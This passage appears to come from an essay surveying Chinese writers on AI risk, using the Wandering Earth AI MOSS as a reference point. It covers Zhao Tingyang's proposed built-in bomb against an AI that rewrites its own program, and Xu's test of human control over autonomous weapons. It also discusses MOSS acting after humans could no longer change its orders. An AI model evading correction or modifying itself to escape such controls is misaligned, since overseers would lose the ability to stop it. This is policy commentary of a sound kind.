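Jiang named *The Terminator* and said its disaster could come true, but he mentioned neither MOSS nor the line. An American film suits a complaint about American policy, and foreign readers are more likely to know this one than MOSS. There is no sign that the meme influenced the policy.

Other Chinese writers on AI risk also use different images. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, written at the Communist Party's Central Party School, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster. Weng's remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and systems redundant enough to tolerate faults. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues from historical materialism that AI's benefits and risks come from how it is used, which ultimately depends on how a society organises production. By this argument, a machine's owners and users matter more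 than any ambitions it might have.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang describes a danger closer to the one in the films, though he was writing in 2018, before either had opened. According to Ding's summary of his essay in *The Bostrom of China?*, Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk. He wants energy to be so plentiful that people and machines needn't compete for it, and a built-in bomb that destroys any AI trying to modify its own program. He also calls for a new politics based on *tianxia*, the idea that Deng later criticised in the prequel. Zhao's bomb would have destroyed MOSS without Liu's vodka, but only if MOSS had tried to rewrite itself. Carrying out its original orders would not have set off the bomb.

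The demand for human control does not specify when people must be able to exercise it. Xu thinks the fear of "killer robots" is exaggerated. He argues that even a drone that fires by itself carries out human intentions, because people decide where it flies and what it may attack, and he finds it hard to imagine any organisation wanting a weapon system wholly outside human control. Rong and Hu offer deterrence as one possible motive, and the planners of the Navigator station had another when they put MOSS in charge. By Xu's test, even MOSS at Jupiter was carrying out human intentions, so a machine can pass the test after people can no longer change its orders.
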